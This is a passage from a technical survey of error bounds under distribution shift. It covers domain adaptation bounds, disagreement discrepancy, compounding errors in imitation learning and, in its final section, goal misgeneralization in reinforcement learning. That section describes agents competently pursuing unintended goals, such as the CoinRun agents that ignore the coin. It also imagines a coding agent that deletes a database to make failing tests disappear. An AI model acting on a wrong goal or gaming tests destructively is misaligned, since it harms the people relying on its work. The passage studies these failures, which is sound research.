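Breitholtz and Johansson built two tasks in which covariate shift and overlap hold by design. In the digit task, the network has to tell digits 0–4 from 5–9. The source contains 11/12 of the MNIST zeros and 1/12 of the MNIST-M zeros, which have photographic backgrounds. The MNIST-M share rises by 1/12 with each digit up to nine, and the remaining images form the target. In the X-ray task, the network has to recognise films with no finding. The source is the Stanford collection plus 20% of the NIH collection, and the target is the rest of the NIH collection. In both tasks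 the largest importance weight is about 11.

Breitholtz and Johansson trained three kinds of network, with five random seeds for most experiments. With priors that used no data, all four bounds were above 1 on both tasks. With data-dependent priors, the bounds were much tighter, and some fell below 1. The additive bound was the tightest overall, but they had to use target labels to compute its last term. The importance-weighted bound was almost as tight and needs no target labels.

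The multiplicative bound was generally looser because it multiplies every source error by the largest weight, even on inputs that are rare in the target. In the MMD bound, the distance between the two sets of images was the largest term at first, and training could not reduce it because it doesn't depend on the network. A bound between ½ and 1 is also of little use on a balanced two-class problem, where random guessing is wrong half the time.

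The X-ray task shows how favourable these conditions are. Every target film comes from the NIH collection, so Stanford films get weight 0 and the NIH films in the source get weight 11. The bound then reduces to an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound on about 22,400 labelled films from the target's own collection. A hospital with that many labelled films of its own could hold them out and measure the error of any fixed network to within about 0.01, at 95% confidence, without any theory of distribution shift.

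Breitholtz and Johansson also treated the importance weights as exactly known and shrank most X-rays to 32 by 32 pixels. Their guarantee covers the average error of networks drawn from Q, not the error of a single trained network. They note that many standard benchmarks, such as adapting from house numbers to handwritten digits, plainly violate overlap. They also cite a 2021 result that overlap between two normal distributions vanishes in high dimensions even when their means barely differ.

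The bounds were no use for deciding when to stop training, because a bound's lowest value did not coincide with the lowest target error. This is because the KL term keeps growing as the network moves away from the prior. Better architectures tended to have lower bounds, but Breitholtz and Johansson consider this inconclusive. They recommend the importance-weighted bound with a data-dependent prior if overlap holds, and otherwise the MMD bound, although nobody can test its smoothness assumption without overlap.

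### More than two classes

The two-predictor decomposition fails with three or more classes, because two predictors can disagree and both be wrong. Sicilia, Atwell and colleagues (2022) proved a bound that avoids this decomposition in *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners*. The bound adds up the average source error of Q, a divergence averaged over networks drawn from Q, a KL term, and a version of λ computed on the two samples instead of the distributions.

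Estimating the divergence for each network drawn requires training another network to agree with it on one sample and disagree with it on the other. With 100 draws, the averaging alone leaves a margin of error of 0.14 at 95% confidence, and reducing that to 0.05 would take about 740 draws. To avoid this repeated training, Sicilia and colleagues compute the divergence only for the network at the centre of Q and add a term for how much its error differs from the average over Q. Their estimates of that term were rarely above 0.04, but computing either that term or λ requires target labels.

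Researchers trained more than 12,000 models on image and text datasets and checked whether a larger estimated divergence went with a larger gap between source and target error. The rank correlation (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) was 0.58 for the divergence that depends on the trained network and 0.54 for the HΔH-divergence. The correlations varied widely between datasets and were only 0.23 and 0.15 on digits, and 0.41 and −0.05 on Amazon reviews. So the estimates give some information about which shifts are harmful, but do not give a reliable bound.

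### Replacing the maximum with a trained critic

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, gave up on bounding the error of every network in H. They take one trained network h and compare it with some other predictor h′ through the disagreement discrepancy

Δ(h, h′) = Pr_T[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] − Pr_S[h(x) ≠ h′(x)]

Suppose one rule y* gives the correct label in both domains. Being wrong is then the same as disagreeing with y*, so their lemma is an identity:

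e_T(h) = e_S(h) + Δ(h, y*)

The last term is the shift gap, which nobody can compute without target labels. In its place, Rosenfeld and Garg train a second predictor, the critic, to agree with h on the source and disagree with it on the target. If a critic can match h on the source and still differ from it on 40% of the target, the true labels might do the same. If no critic can manage much disagreement, the error is probably low. Their key assumption is that the true labels are no worse for h than the critic is:

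Δ(h, y*) ≤ Δ(h, critic)

With n_S held-out source examples and n_T unlabelled target inputs, it then holds with probability at least 1 − δ that

e_T(h) ≤ ê_S(h) + Δ̂(h, critic) + √[ (n_S + 4n_T)·ln(1/δ) / (2·n_S·n_T) ]

where Δ̂ is the discrepancy measured on the two samples. Suppose h has a source error of 5%, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of source inputs and 40% of target inputs. With 10,000 examples of each kind and 99% confidence, the bound is 0.05 + 0.37 + 0.03 = 0.45.

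The sampling term is small because both predictors are fixed before anyone looks at the held-out data, so Hoeffding's inequality is enough. Estimating the maximum over all possible critics would take a number of unlabelled samples that depends on the VC dimension of the critic class, as Stavropoulos notes. That maximum is the discrepancy d_h of Zhang and colleagues, whose bound also contains λ. The assumption removes both λ and the need to find the maximum.

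The critics are linear classifiers on either the network's last-layer features or its logits, the scores it gives each class. Rosenfeld and Garg justify this choice with experiments in which linear classifiers on such features did well even under large shifts. If y* is one of the critics, the best critic has at least as large a discrepancy as y*, so the assumption holds for that critic. They also argue that real labels are not chosen to make h fail, since otherwise networks would have 0% accuracy after a shift.

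Training may not find the best critic, and a weak critic makes the bound too low. The critic's quality depends partly on the loss function used to train it. On held-out data, critics trained with one earlier loss reached an average discrepancy of 0.17, compared with 0.33 for the loss that Rosenfeld and Garg designed. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) proves that existing losses for this task are inconsistent, meaning that optimising them need not maximise the true discrepancy even with unlimited data, and proposes a provably consistent one.

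### How often the bound held

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image benchmarks, covering everyday objects, satellite images taken in different years, and tumour slides from different hospitals. Some of the shifts were artificial, such as added frost or blur. They trained the networks with and without unlabelled target data.

The comparison methods predict accuracy from unlabelled data without claiming a guarantee. One, average thresholded confidence (ATC), picks a confidence threshold such that the share of source examples above it equals the source accuracy, then predicts that the target accuracy is the share of target examples above the same threshold. Another, confidence optimal transport (COT), measures how far the network's target predictions lie from the source labels. The table leaves out networks trained with domain-adversarial methods.

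| Method | Shifts where the true error was no higher than predicted | Average gap between predicted and true error |
|---|---|---|
| ATC | 28.9% | 6.7 points |
| COT | 25.5% | 7.0 points |
| Critic on features | 100% | 28.1 points |
| Critic on logits | 98.9% | 14.9 points |
| Critic on logits, no sampling term | 75.6% | 8.9 points |

With the critic on logits, the bound failed on about one shift in 90, where it was too low by only 0.1 points. But it is loose. A network with a true error of 10% would typically get a bound of about 25%, or 38% with the critic on features. A bound that size can rule out a collapse in accuracy at a new hospital, but it can't confirm that the network is as accurate there as before. Small samples cause part of this looseness. With 68 target images, as in one benchmark, the sampling term alone is at least 0.18.

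ATC and COT come closer to the true error on average but usually underestimate it, and by more as accuracy drops. Rosenfeld and Garg tried to correct this by shifting each method's predictions by a constant, chosen on all datasets but one to give 95% coverage. On the held-out datasets, ATC then covered 94.4% of shifts, with an average gap of 15.0 points, about the same as the critic on logits. On the shifts it did not cover, it underestimated the error by 8.8 points on average.

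Restricting the critics further tightens the bound but eventually makes it invalid. When Rosenfeld and Garg kept only a small fraction of the principal components of the features, the bound failed on many shifts. They found that slow, erratic training of the critic to agree with h on the source is a warning sign, which can be checked without target labels. Loosening the cut-off for this sign reduced the average gap from 14 to 10 points, but also reduced the share of valid bounds from 96% to 73%.

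### Features trained to hide the domain

Domain-adversarial training makes the assumption less plausible because it removes information that distinguishes source inputs from target inputs. If a critic agrees with h on most of the source and disagrees with it on much of the target, we can predict an input's domain by guessing source when the two agree and target when they disagree. On a balanced mixture, this prediction is right with probability (1 + Δ)/2, where Δ is the critic's discrepancy. So if no classifier on the features can identify the domain more than 55% of the time, no critic can have a discrepancy above 0.1.

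The true labels are not limited in this way. In the example of Zhao and colleagues, the shifted features have the same distribution in both domains, but their labels are reversed. Every critic on those features has a discrepancy of 0, so the bound for a predictor with no source error is 0, even though its target error is 1.

For networks trained adversarially, the bound with critics on logits held on only 75% of shifts and was too low by 4.7 points on average when it failed. With critics on the full features, it held on all shifts, but with a gap of 19.2 points. Rosenfeld and Garg had expected such failures because of the argument above, and they consider this predictability an advantage of the method.

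### Is "almost provable" a guarantee?

The probability δ accounts only for random variation in the samples, not for whether the assumption holds. The assumption is strong because, as Rosenfeld and Garg point out, it is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling terms. Assuming that the labels are no worse than the critic amounts to assuming that the target error is no higher than the bound.

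In the twelve-point example, "always 0" has no source error, and the best critic among thresholds disagrees with it on one of the six target points, so the bound is 1/6 before the sampling term. If the even points have label 1, the target error is 1. Allowing every possible rule as a critic would make the bound valid again but raise it to 1.

The method also assumes that both domains share one labelling rule. In the earlier example, one of two hospitals labels an extra 5% of films as pneumonia, but their distributions of films are identical, so every critic has a discrepancy of 0. The bound for a network that fits the first hospital's labels perfectly is then just the sampling term, even though the network has 5% error at the second.

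With target labels, one can sometimes prove afterwards that the assumption held, by checking that the measured target error is far enough below the bound. Rosenfeld and Garg did this for shifts with at least 500 test images, at a failure probability of one in a million. The check succeeded for 55.7% of shifts with critics on features and 25.7% with critics on logits. For the remaining shifts, it could not determine whether the assumption held. The check provides evidence about the method, but it doesn't help the hospital that wanted a prediction, because the target error has already been measured by then.

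The case for trusting the bound on a new shift therefore rests on how well it held in past tests. Rosenfeld and Garg accept that bounding error under shift is impossible without assumptions, but argue that their assumption is simple enough for a person to judge, unlike the conditions under which ATC works. That is an advantage, but the 90 or so tests come from only 11 datasets, with several shifts and training methods applied to each. Even if the 11 were independent draws from the shifts that matter, and the bound had held on every one, a failure rate of 24% would still be consistent with the results at 95% confidence. Data from a new hospital or a new kind of scanner also may not resemble any of the 11 datasets.

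### Discounting the overlap

*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) tries to tighten the bound by changing how the critic is trained. Where source and target inputs overlap, the original training objective rewards the critic both for agreeing with h and for disagreeing with it. The resulting critic often disagrees with h more than necessary, which raises the bound. Mishra and Liu first train a domain classifier, then multiply each target example's disagreement loss by the estimated probability that the example came from the target, so inputs that are plausible in both domains contribute less.

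The new bound also assumes that, in the region of overlap, h disagrees with the true labels no more often on the target than on the source. For any given critic, the new bound is no tighter in theory, so the whole gain comes from ending up with a less pessimistic critic.

In their comparison, which leaves out adversarially trained networks, critics on logits gave these results:

| Bound | Shifts where it held | Average gap from the true error |
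|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.9% | 15.3 points |
| Overlap-aware | 93.4% | 11.9 points |

Both bounds used δ = 0.01, so if their assumptions are true, they should fail through sampling luck on about 1% of shifts. The overlap-aware bound failed on 6.6%. Mishra and Liu suspect that the domain classifier sometimes overestimates the overlap, which lets the critic agree with h where it should not. The failures were mostly small, averaging 2.9 points.

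### Large models

Results for large models are scarce. Mishra and Liu added one language dataset, online comments represented by features from the language model BERT, and reported encouraging results. They left large language models to future work because both disagreement and overlap would need new definitions. Two correct answers can differ in every word, so counting how often two models produce different text would not measure how often either is wrong.

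Papers on large models cite the classic bound, but often as an analogy. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) study how to choose among public models for driving and robotics when the vehicle and its sensors are already fixed. They divide the performance loss into parts caused by missing sensor information, slow computation and distribution shift. They use Ben-David and colleagues' bound for data from two domains to argue that local data can repair only the loss from distribution shift, since the best weight on source data shrinks as the local sample grows.

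Huang and colleagues do not estimate the divergence or λ for any model, so they do not compute a value of the bound. Their procedure first excludes models that lack the right sensor inputs or run too slowly, then ranks the rest by a benchmark score relevant to the target. On a full-scale vehicle, the speed requirement removed the two models with the highest scores, neither of which could complete a trip. The model they selected passed four of five test drives. The bound they cite assumes inputs drawn from a fixed target distribution, but they want to predict the loss over a whole drive, such as collisions, where each action changes what the cameras record next.

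## What happens when a policy's own errors cause the shift?

A self-driving car's actions affect its later inputs, so a bound for a shift fixed in advance does not cover it. A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each state, and a state is everything about the current situation that affects what happens next, such as the car's position and speed. The horizon T is the number of actions in one run. Imitation learning trains a policy on demonstrations, which record the states an expert passed through and the action the expert took in each. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains a classifier on these pairs as ordinary labelled examples.

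The source distribution is over the states that the expert visits, and the target distribution is over the states that the learned policy visits. The expert would choose the same action in a state whether the expert or the policy had reached it, so the covariate shift assumption holds. But the policy may reach states that the expert never would, so overlap can fail and importance weights may be undefined. Nobody can sample the target before the policy exists, and retraining the policy changes the target.

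### The T²ε bound

If a human driver always stays near the centre of the lane, the demonstrations contain no examples of steering back from the edge. A cloned policy that drifts to the edge is in a state unlike any in its training data, so it is more likely to make another mistake and drift further. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, described this as compounding errors and proved a bound that grows with the square of the horizon.

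Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let J(π) be the expected total cost of a run of T steps under policy π. The expert π* always takes the same action in a given state. Let ε be the probability that π disagrees with the expert in a state the expert visits, averaged over the T steps. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

To see why, suppose π and the expert start in the same state and face the same random events in the environment. They pass through the same states until π first chooses a different action, so their runs can differ only if π disagrees with the expert somewhere along the expert's run. The probabilities of disagreement at the T steps add up to Tε, so the chance of at least one disagreement is at most Tε. If they disagree, the extra cost is at most T.

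The bound is tight. Suppose a wrong first action puts the car in a ditch, where every step costs 1 whatever the policy does, while the expert's runs cost nothing. A policy that gets the first action wrong in a fraction Tε of runs, and otherwise copies the expert perfectly, has an average error rate of ε and an expected cost of Tε · T = T²ε. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives the cost in Ross and Bagnell's own example as (1 − εT)·J(π*) + T²ε, which equals T²ε when the expert's cost, J(π*), is 0.

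The table uses T = 100. In the last column, the policy is equally likely to make a mistake at every step, and any mistake leads to the ditch.

| Error rate ε | Bound on extra cost | Extra cost, mistakes only at the first step | Extra cost, mistakes equally likely at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 37 |

A policy that is 99% accurate on the expert's states therefore has a vacuous bound over 100 steps, because the total cost of 100 steps can never exceed 100. On 100 independent inputs, the same error rate would mean one mistake on average. With a horizon of 1,000 steps, keeping the bound at 10 requires an error rate of one in 100,000.

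Errors can also compound when a later mistake sometimes undoes an earlier one. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. His error formula fits a model that should copy a yes/no symbol but flips it with probability ε. With ε = 0.01, the model averages one mistake per 100 symbols when it is given the correct previous symbol each time, but about 29 when it reads its own output.

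### DAgger

More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a linear controller to imitate a human expert's steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. The controller kept falling off, and extra laps from the expert did not improve it, because the laps were all alike and did not show how to recover from mistakes.

Their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects training data in the states that the learner itself reaches:

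1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Have the expert label each of those states with the right action, and add them to the dataset.
4. Train a new policy on the whole dataset and return to step 2.
5. After N rounds, keep the policy that performs best in validation.

Let ε′ be the error rate of π on the states that π itself reaches. Let u be the most that one wrong action in such a state can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Consider a run in which π acts for the first t steps and the expert finishes. Letting π act for one more step raises the expected cost by at most u times the probability that π disagrees with the expert at that step. Going from a run with only the expert to a run with only π takes T such changes, so

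J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε′

For T = 100, ε′ = 0.01 and u = 3, the extra cost is at most 3. The recoverability condition requires u to stay small as T grows, which holds if the expert can get back to normal within a few steps of any mistake. In the ditch example u is 100, so the bound is no better than T²ε.

DAgger guarantees that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, some policy π in the sequence has J(π) of at most J(π*) + uTε_N plus a constant. Here ε_N is the lowest average loss that any single policy in the class achieves on the states from all rounds. It can exceed ε because the policy has to handle recoveries as well as normal driving. The theorem assumes unlimited runs in each round and a strongly convex loss that is never below the 0–1 loss. With only a few runs per round, the number of rounds proven sufficient grows as u²T², which is about 90,000 in this example, ignoring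 constants.

In practice far fewer rounds were enough. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the DAgger controller never fell off the track. The task was favourable because the game puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track, which limits the harm from any mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because the expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them. The DAgger player learned to get unstuck and travelled about 3,000 units per stage on average, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

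The gain was smaller in a handwriting task, where the only input that depended on the model's earlier output was the previous letter. A model that read each letter separately got 82% right, one trained with the correct previous letter got 83.6%, and one trained with DAgger got 85.5%.

### How many demonstrations does any learner need?

The T²ε bound takes the error rate ε as given, whereas a learner chooses its policy from data. Ross and Bagnell's example shows that some policy with error rate ε has a large extra cost, but plain cloning would not pick that policy. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that cloning copies the expert perfectly in this example after a single demonstration.

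Rajaraman and colleagues therefore studied how the extra cost depends on the number of demonstrations N. Their setting has K possible states, and the expert may follow a different rule at each of the T steps. If the expert is deterministic, a cloned policy can copy it wherever a demonstration shows what to do, so the policy errs only in states that no demonstration reached at that step. These states have an expected probability of at most about K/N. Substituting this for ε gives an extra cost of about K·T²/N.

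No learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case, even if it can query the expert during N runs of its own. In the proof, the expert's action always leads to a new state drawn at random, and any other action leads to a state with no reward for the rest of the run. Most states are rare, with probability 1/(N + 1) each. At a given step, each rare state has about a 37% chance of being missing from all N demonstrations, and then the learner can only guess. Queries don't help, because a learner that departs from the expert's actions ends up in the state with no reward, where it can learn nothing useful from the expert.

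This is consistent with DAgger's linear bound, because a single mistake in the lower-bound construction can ruin the rest of the run, so u is about T. Asking the expert helps when the learner can recover from mistakes, which it cannot do in this construction.

Knowing how the environment responds to each action also helps. Rajaraman and colleagues' method for this case copies the expert in the states seen in half of the demonstrations. In the remaining states, it chooses actions to make its runs resemble the other half. It falls short of the expert by at most about K·T^(3/2)/N or T·√(K/N), whichever is smaller. This requires a deterministic expert and an optimisation that can be computationally hard.

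### Counting runs instead of steps

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain cloning can avoid the quadratic growth without any queries to the expert. Their learner minimises the log loss, the sum of −ln π(a|x) over every action a that the expert took and the state x in which it took it. Suppose that the expert is deterministic and belongs to a finite policy class Π, and that the total reward of a run lies between 0 and R. With n demonstrations and probability at least 1 − δ, the cloned policy's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

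8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

The horizon T does not appear in the formula. If the reward at each step can be up to 1, R equals T and the bound on the shortfall grows linearly with T. If the only reward is one point for finishing the task, R is 1 and the bound is the same for 10 steps as for 10,000, provided that Π doesn't grow.

The improvement comes from tightening the step in the T²ε proof that adds up the probabilities of disagreement. Suppose T = 100 and a policy departs from the expert in 1% of the expert's runs. If it disagrees at one step in each of those runs, ε is 0.0001 and T²ε is 1. If it disagrees at all 100 steps, ε is 0.01 and T²ε is 100. The expected extra cost is at most 1 in both cases, because 99% of runs are identical to the expert's.

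Foster and colleagues bound the share of runs with any disagreement directly. Minimising log loss picks the policy under which the demonstrated runs are most likely, so standard results on maximum likelihood limit the distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions of whole runs. This limit shrinks at a rate of ln|Π|/n and doesn't depend on T. The share of runs with a disagreement is at most a constant times that distance, and each such run loses at most R.

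The quadratic lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues still holds because ln|Π| can depend on T. With two actions, ln|Π| is T·K·ln 2 if the policy can follow a separate rule at each step, and the shortfall is quadratic again when the reward per step can be up to 1. If one rule covers all steps, ln|Π| is only K·ln 2. The table shows roughly how many demonstrations keep the loss within 10% of the horizon for K = 50, ignoring constants.

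| Setting | T = 100 | T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rule for each step | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Separate rule for each step, known environment | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| One rule for all steps, log loss | 350 | 350 |

Neural-network policies normally use the same weights at every step, so the last row is closer to practice. For such policies, Foster and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee a shortfall below a constant times T/n for every class, even if it can query the expert and u is 1. Querying the expert can still help with some classes, for example when the expert's first action is hard to predict but a mistake there is easy to correct.

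If the expert acts at random, the shortfall can be as large as T·√(ln|Π|/n), again ignoring constants, and the number of demonstrations needed rises from 350 to 3,500. Keeping the shortfall within 1% of the horizon would take about 3,500 demonstrations from a deterministic expert and 350,000 from a random one.

The most fragile condition is that the expert belongs to Π. If the best policy in Π still disagrees with the expert at a rate ε₀, then under cloning with the 0–1 loss, the cloned policy's total cost can exceed the expert's by up to about T²ε₀, however many demonstrations there are. This could explain why the cloned kart did not improve, since a linear controller that sees a 25 × 19 pixel image probably can't reproduce a human driver's steering. Log loss restores a horizon-free bound only if some policy in Π closely matches the expert's distribution of whole runs, which is a stronger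 requirement than a low error rate per step.

Foster and colleagues met this condition in their tests by giving the learner the same network architecture as the expert. They scaled rewards so that the expert averaged at most 1 at every horizon. The learner's shortfall did not grow significantly with the horizon for a simulated walker or the Atari game BeamRider.

### Continuous actions

These results count an action as correct only if it is identical to the expert's, which suits discrete actions, such as pressing one of a few buttons, but not continuous ones, such as setting a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) considers an expert whose action is a function of one number between 0 and 1, with slope at most 1. From n noiseless samples, a learner can estimate any such function to within about 1/n, but its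 expected 0–1 loss is 1 because its estimates almost never match the expert's actions exactly. The T²ε bound is then vacuous, and so is the log-loss bound, which requires the learner's distribution of runs to approach the expert's.

The effect of a small error depends on whether deviations shrink or grow over a run. Suppose the environment and the policy together shrink any deviation by 10% per step. If the policy adds a new error of 1 millimetre at every step, the total deviation never exceeds 1 centimetre. If they instead enlarge deviations by 5% per step, a single 1-millimetre error grows to 13 centimetres after 100 steps and 17 metres after 200.

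Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if deviations shrink under the learned policy, its extra cost is at most a constant times its error on the expert's states, whatever the horizon. But a learner that doesn't know how the environment responds can't be sure that they will shrink. Their main theorem describes a family of problems that look easy:

- The environment and the expert are smooth and deterministic.
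- Deviations shrink exponentially fast both when the expert acts and when the system receives no input.
- The learner sees n demonstrations and cannot interact with the environment.
- The learner must return a "simple" policy, which is smooth, depends only on the current state, and has the same random noise in every state, if any.

Some learner achieves an error of about ε_n = n^(−s/k) on the expert's states, where s measures smoothness and k is roughly the number of state variables. But for every learner that returns a simple policy, there is a problem in the family on which its extra cost is at least a constant times

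min{ 1.05^T · ε_n, 1/(M·L²) }

L and M limit how sharply the policy can vary. With s = 2, k = 4 and 10,000 demonstrations, ε_n is 0.01. If we ignore constants, 1.05^T·ε_n reaches 1 at about 95 steps. Keeping it below 1 for 200 steps would take about 300 million demonstrations.

The proof uses two environments, each with an expert that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. The demonstrations aren't enough to tell which environment is the real one. Doing nothing would be stable in both but would not imitate either expert. A simple policy that imitates well therefore makes deviations grow in one of the two environments.

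The result is consistent with that of Foster and colleagues, who assume a finite policy class, so a learner with enough data can identify the expert exactly. With an infinite class of smooth policies, a small error remains at any sample size, and the dynamics can amplify it. Rounding the actions to a grid would allow exact matches, but the rounding error can compound in the same way. Errors did not grow like this in Foster and colleagues' simulated walker, which also has continuous actions. This is possible because the theorem is about the worst problem in a family.

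A learner that knows the dynamics can avoid the exponential growth by restricting itself to policies that keep the system stable. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning works if the expert's demonstrations are spread widely enough over the states, even in environments that are unstable without the expert. Without that spread, exponential growth in an unstable environment is unavoidable for any method that learns from demonstrations alone.

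Policies that are not simple can also avoid the lower bound. In a simulation of the hard problem, standard cloning accumulated large errors, while a diffusion policy, which can represent complicated distributions of actions, did better. Action chunking, which commits the policy to 4 or 8 actions at a time, improved it further. However, applying no control eventually beat every learned policy, because this environment returns to rest by itself.

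### Language models and long tasks

A language model chooses one token at a time, and its state is the text so far. Foster and colleagues note that log-loss cloning is the basis of such models, which also share their weights across steps. Both facts favour error that grows slowly with the horizon. However, the human expert is random, because people write the same thing in different ways, and no network reproduces human writing exactly.

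Their language test used strings of brackets. A transformer had to close every open bracket in the right order, learning from the output of an expert, another transformer trained on the same task. Unlike in the walker and Atari tests, the shortfall grew with the length of the string. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer strings requiring a more complex expert network. As support, they show that a rough measure of the expert's complexity, based on the sizes of its weight matrices, also rose with length.

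A policy can fail more often on longer tasks because it has more chances to make a mistake, or because its earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. The test does not separate these two reasons, and the same difficulty affects agents that use a language model to take a series of actions. An agent with a constant 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step would finish 37% of 100-step tasks and 13% of 200-step tasks without any compounding. A falling success rate is therefore not evidence of compounding by itself. A direct test would compare the agent's error rate in states taken from successful expert runs with its error rate in states it reached through its own actions, at the same point in the task.

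The harm from an agent's mistakes also depends on u. A coding agent that runs tests after each change and can undo it may lose only a few steps to a mistake. If it deletes the only copy of a database, it may fail the whole task. With an error rate of 1% in the states it reaches and a horizon of 1,000, the linear bound on extra cost is 30 when u is 3 and vacuous once u reaches 100.

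## Can an error bound tell a wrong goal from a lack of ability?

A coding agent that deletes the only copy of a database may have mistyped a path, or it may have learned to make failing tests disappear by any means. In the bounds on compounding errors, either deletion is one wrong action. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, treat these as different kinds of failure. In capability misgeneralization, a system under shift loses the competence it showed in training. In goal misgeneralization, it stays competent but pursues an unintended goal.

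Telling a wrong goal from a lack of ability matters because a remedy for one can worsen the other. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans with two learned models, one of how the environment responds to actions and one of the reward. A better model of the environment would probably reduce capability misgeneralization. But if the reward model is biased, the policy would then plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

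### Two definitions

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare two explanations of a run τ, the sequence of states and actions that a policy produces. Either an agent pursuing some reward function R produced the run, or a "device" did, meaning a fixed rule d that maps observations to actions:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ|R) · prior(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ|d) · prior(d)

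A policy goal misgeneralizes if it earns low reward in the new environment and, on average over its runs, p_agt exceeds p_dev. Langosco and colleagues checked this definition on a 20 × 20 grid, using runs they scripted to imitate each kind of behaviour. A lower −log p means a better explanation of the run.

| Scripted behaviour | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
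| Goal moves, policy goes to its old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moves, policy wanders at random | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Goal moves, policy finds it | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test distinguished a wrong goal from a lack of ability. However, it needs a prior over possible goals, which is hard to choose, and its sums quickly become intractable in larger environments.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) add the condition that the system must still be able to achieve the intended goal. They take this to mean that it would do the task well after a little tuning, relative to the training needed to learn the task from scratch. One of their agents had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability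 failure. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner skilfully around the obstacles and repeatedly incurred penalties, although it could observe them.

### CoinRun

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and avoids monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10, for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end. They then put the coin in random places the agents could reach. The agents generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level.

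The success rate alone does not show whether an agent has learned the wrong goal. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, which looks like partial success. But a script that only moved and jumped to the right, at random, got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. Shah and colleagues likewise found that their agent earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible. Langosco and colleagues' agent, however, missed the coin less often than a policy that could not see it would have.

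Further experiments narrowed down what the agent was pursuing. "Go right" and "go to the end wall" produce the same behaviour in ordinary levels, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which fits "go right". But the network's critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, which fits "go to the end wall". One trained system can therefore contain two different wrong goals.

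Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour at test time. In the replication by Shah and colleagues, varying the coin's position within the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

### One bound for both failures

The papers that define these failures do not apply domain adaptation bounds to them. The argument below is an inference from the definitions and the bounds, and the example is invented.

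A coin is in one of ten rooms along a corridor, and each input is a picture showing which room holds it. The policy opens one room and is wrong if the coin is not there. In training, the coin is always in room 10 and a lamp is lit above that room's door. At deployment, the coin is in a random room and every lamp is off. Policy A always opens room 10. Policy B opens the room with the lit lamp, or a random room if no lamp is lit. A has the wrong goal, and B has lost the cue it needs to find the coin.

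Let H contain A, B and the policy that opens the coin's room. All three agree on every training input, and any two of them disagree on 90% of deployment inputs, so half the HΔH-divergence is 0.9. The coin policy makes no errors in training or deployment, so the joint error λ is 0.

| Policy | Source error | Bound on target error | Target error | Target error if "room 10" is the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
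| Open the coin's room | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| A | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Every term of the bound is the same for A and B. The divergence d_h depends on the predictor, but it is also 0.9 for both policies, as is the disagreement discrepancy of the best critic. The bound is tight, since it equals the true error of both policies. Even a full set of target labels would only confirm that each policy is wrong 90% of the time.

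The bound is also 0.9 for the policy that always finds the coin, so a large bound is not evidence of a wrong goal, lost ability, or even failure. A small bound is more useful because it limits errors from any cause. If a valid bound puts the target error at 1%, the policy opens the wrong room at most 1% of the time. This holds only if the loss measures whether the policy finds the coin. If the loss instead counts only failures to open room 10, A has a valid bound of 0 and still misses the coin 90% of the time.

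### Naming the rival goal

The last column of the table separates A from B. Computing it requires no target labels, because the room a policy opens is observable. But somebody has to think of "open room 10" as a rival goal, and the runs have to come from deployment, because all three policies always open room 10 in training.

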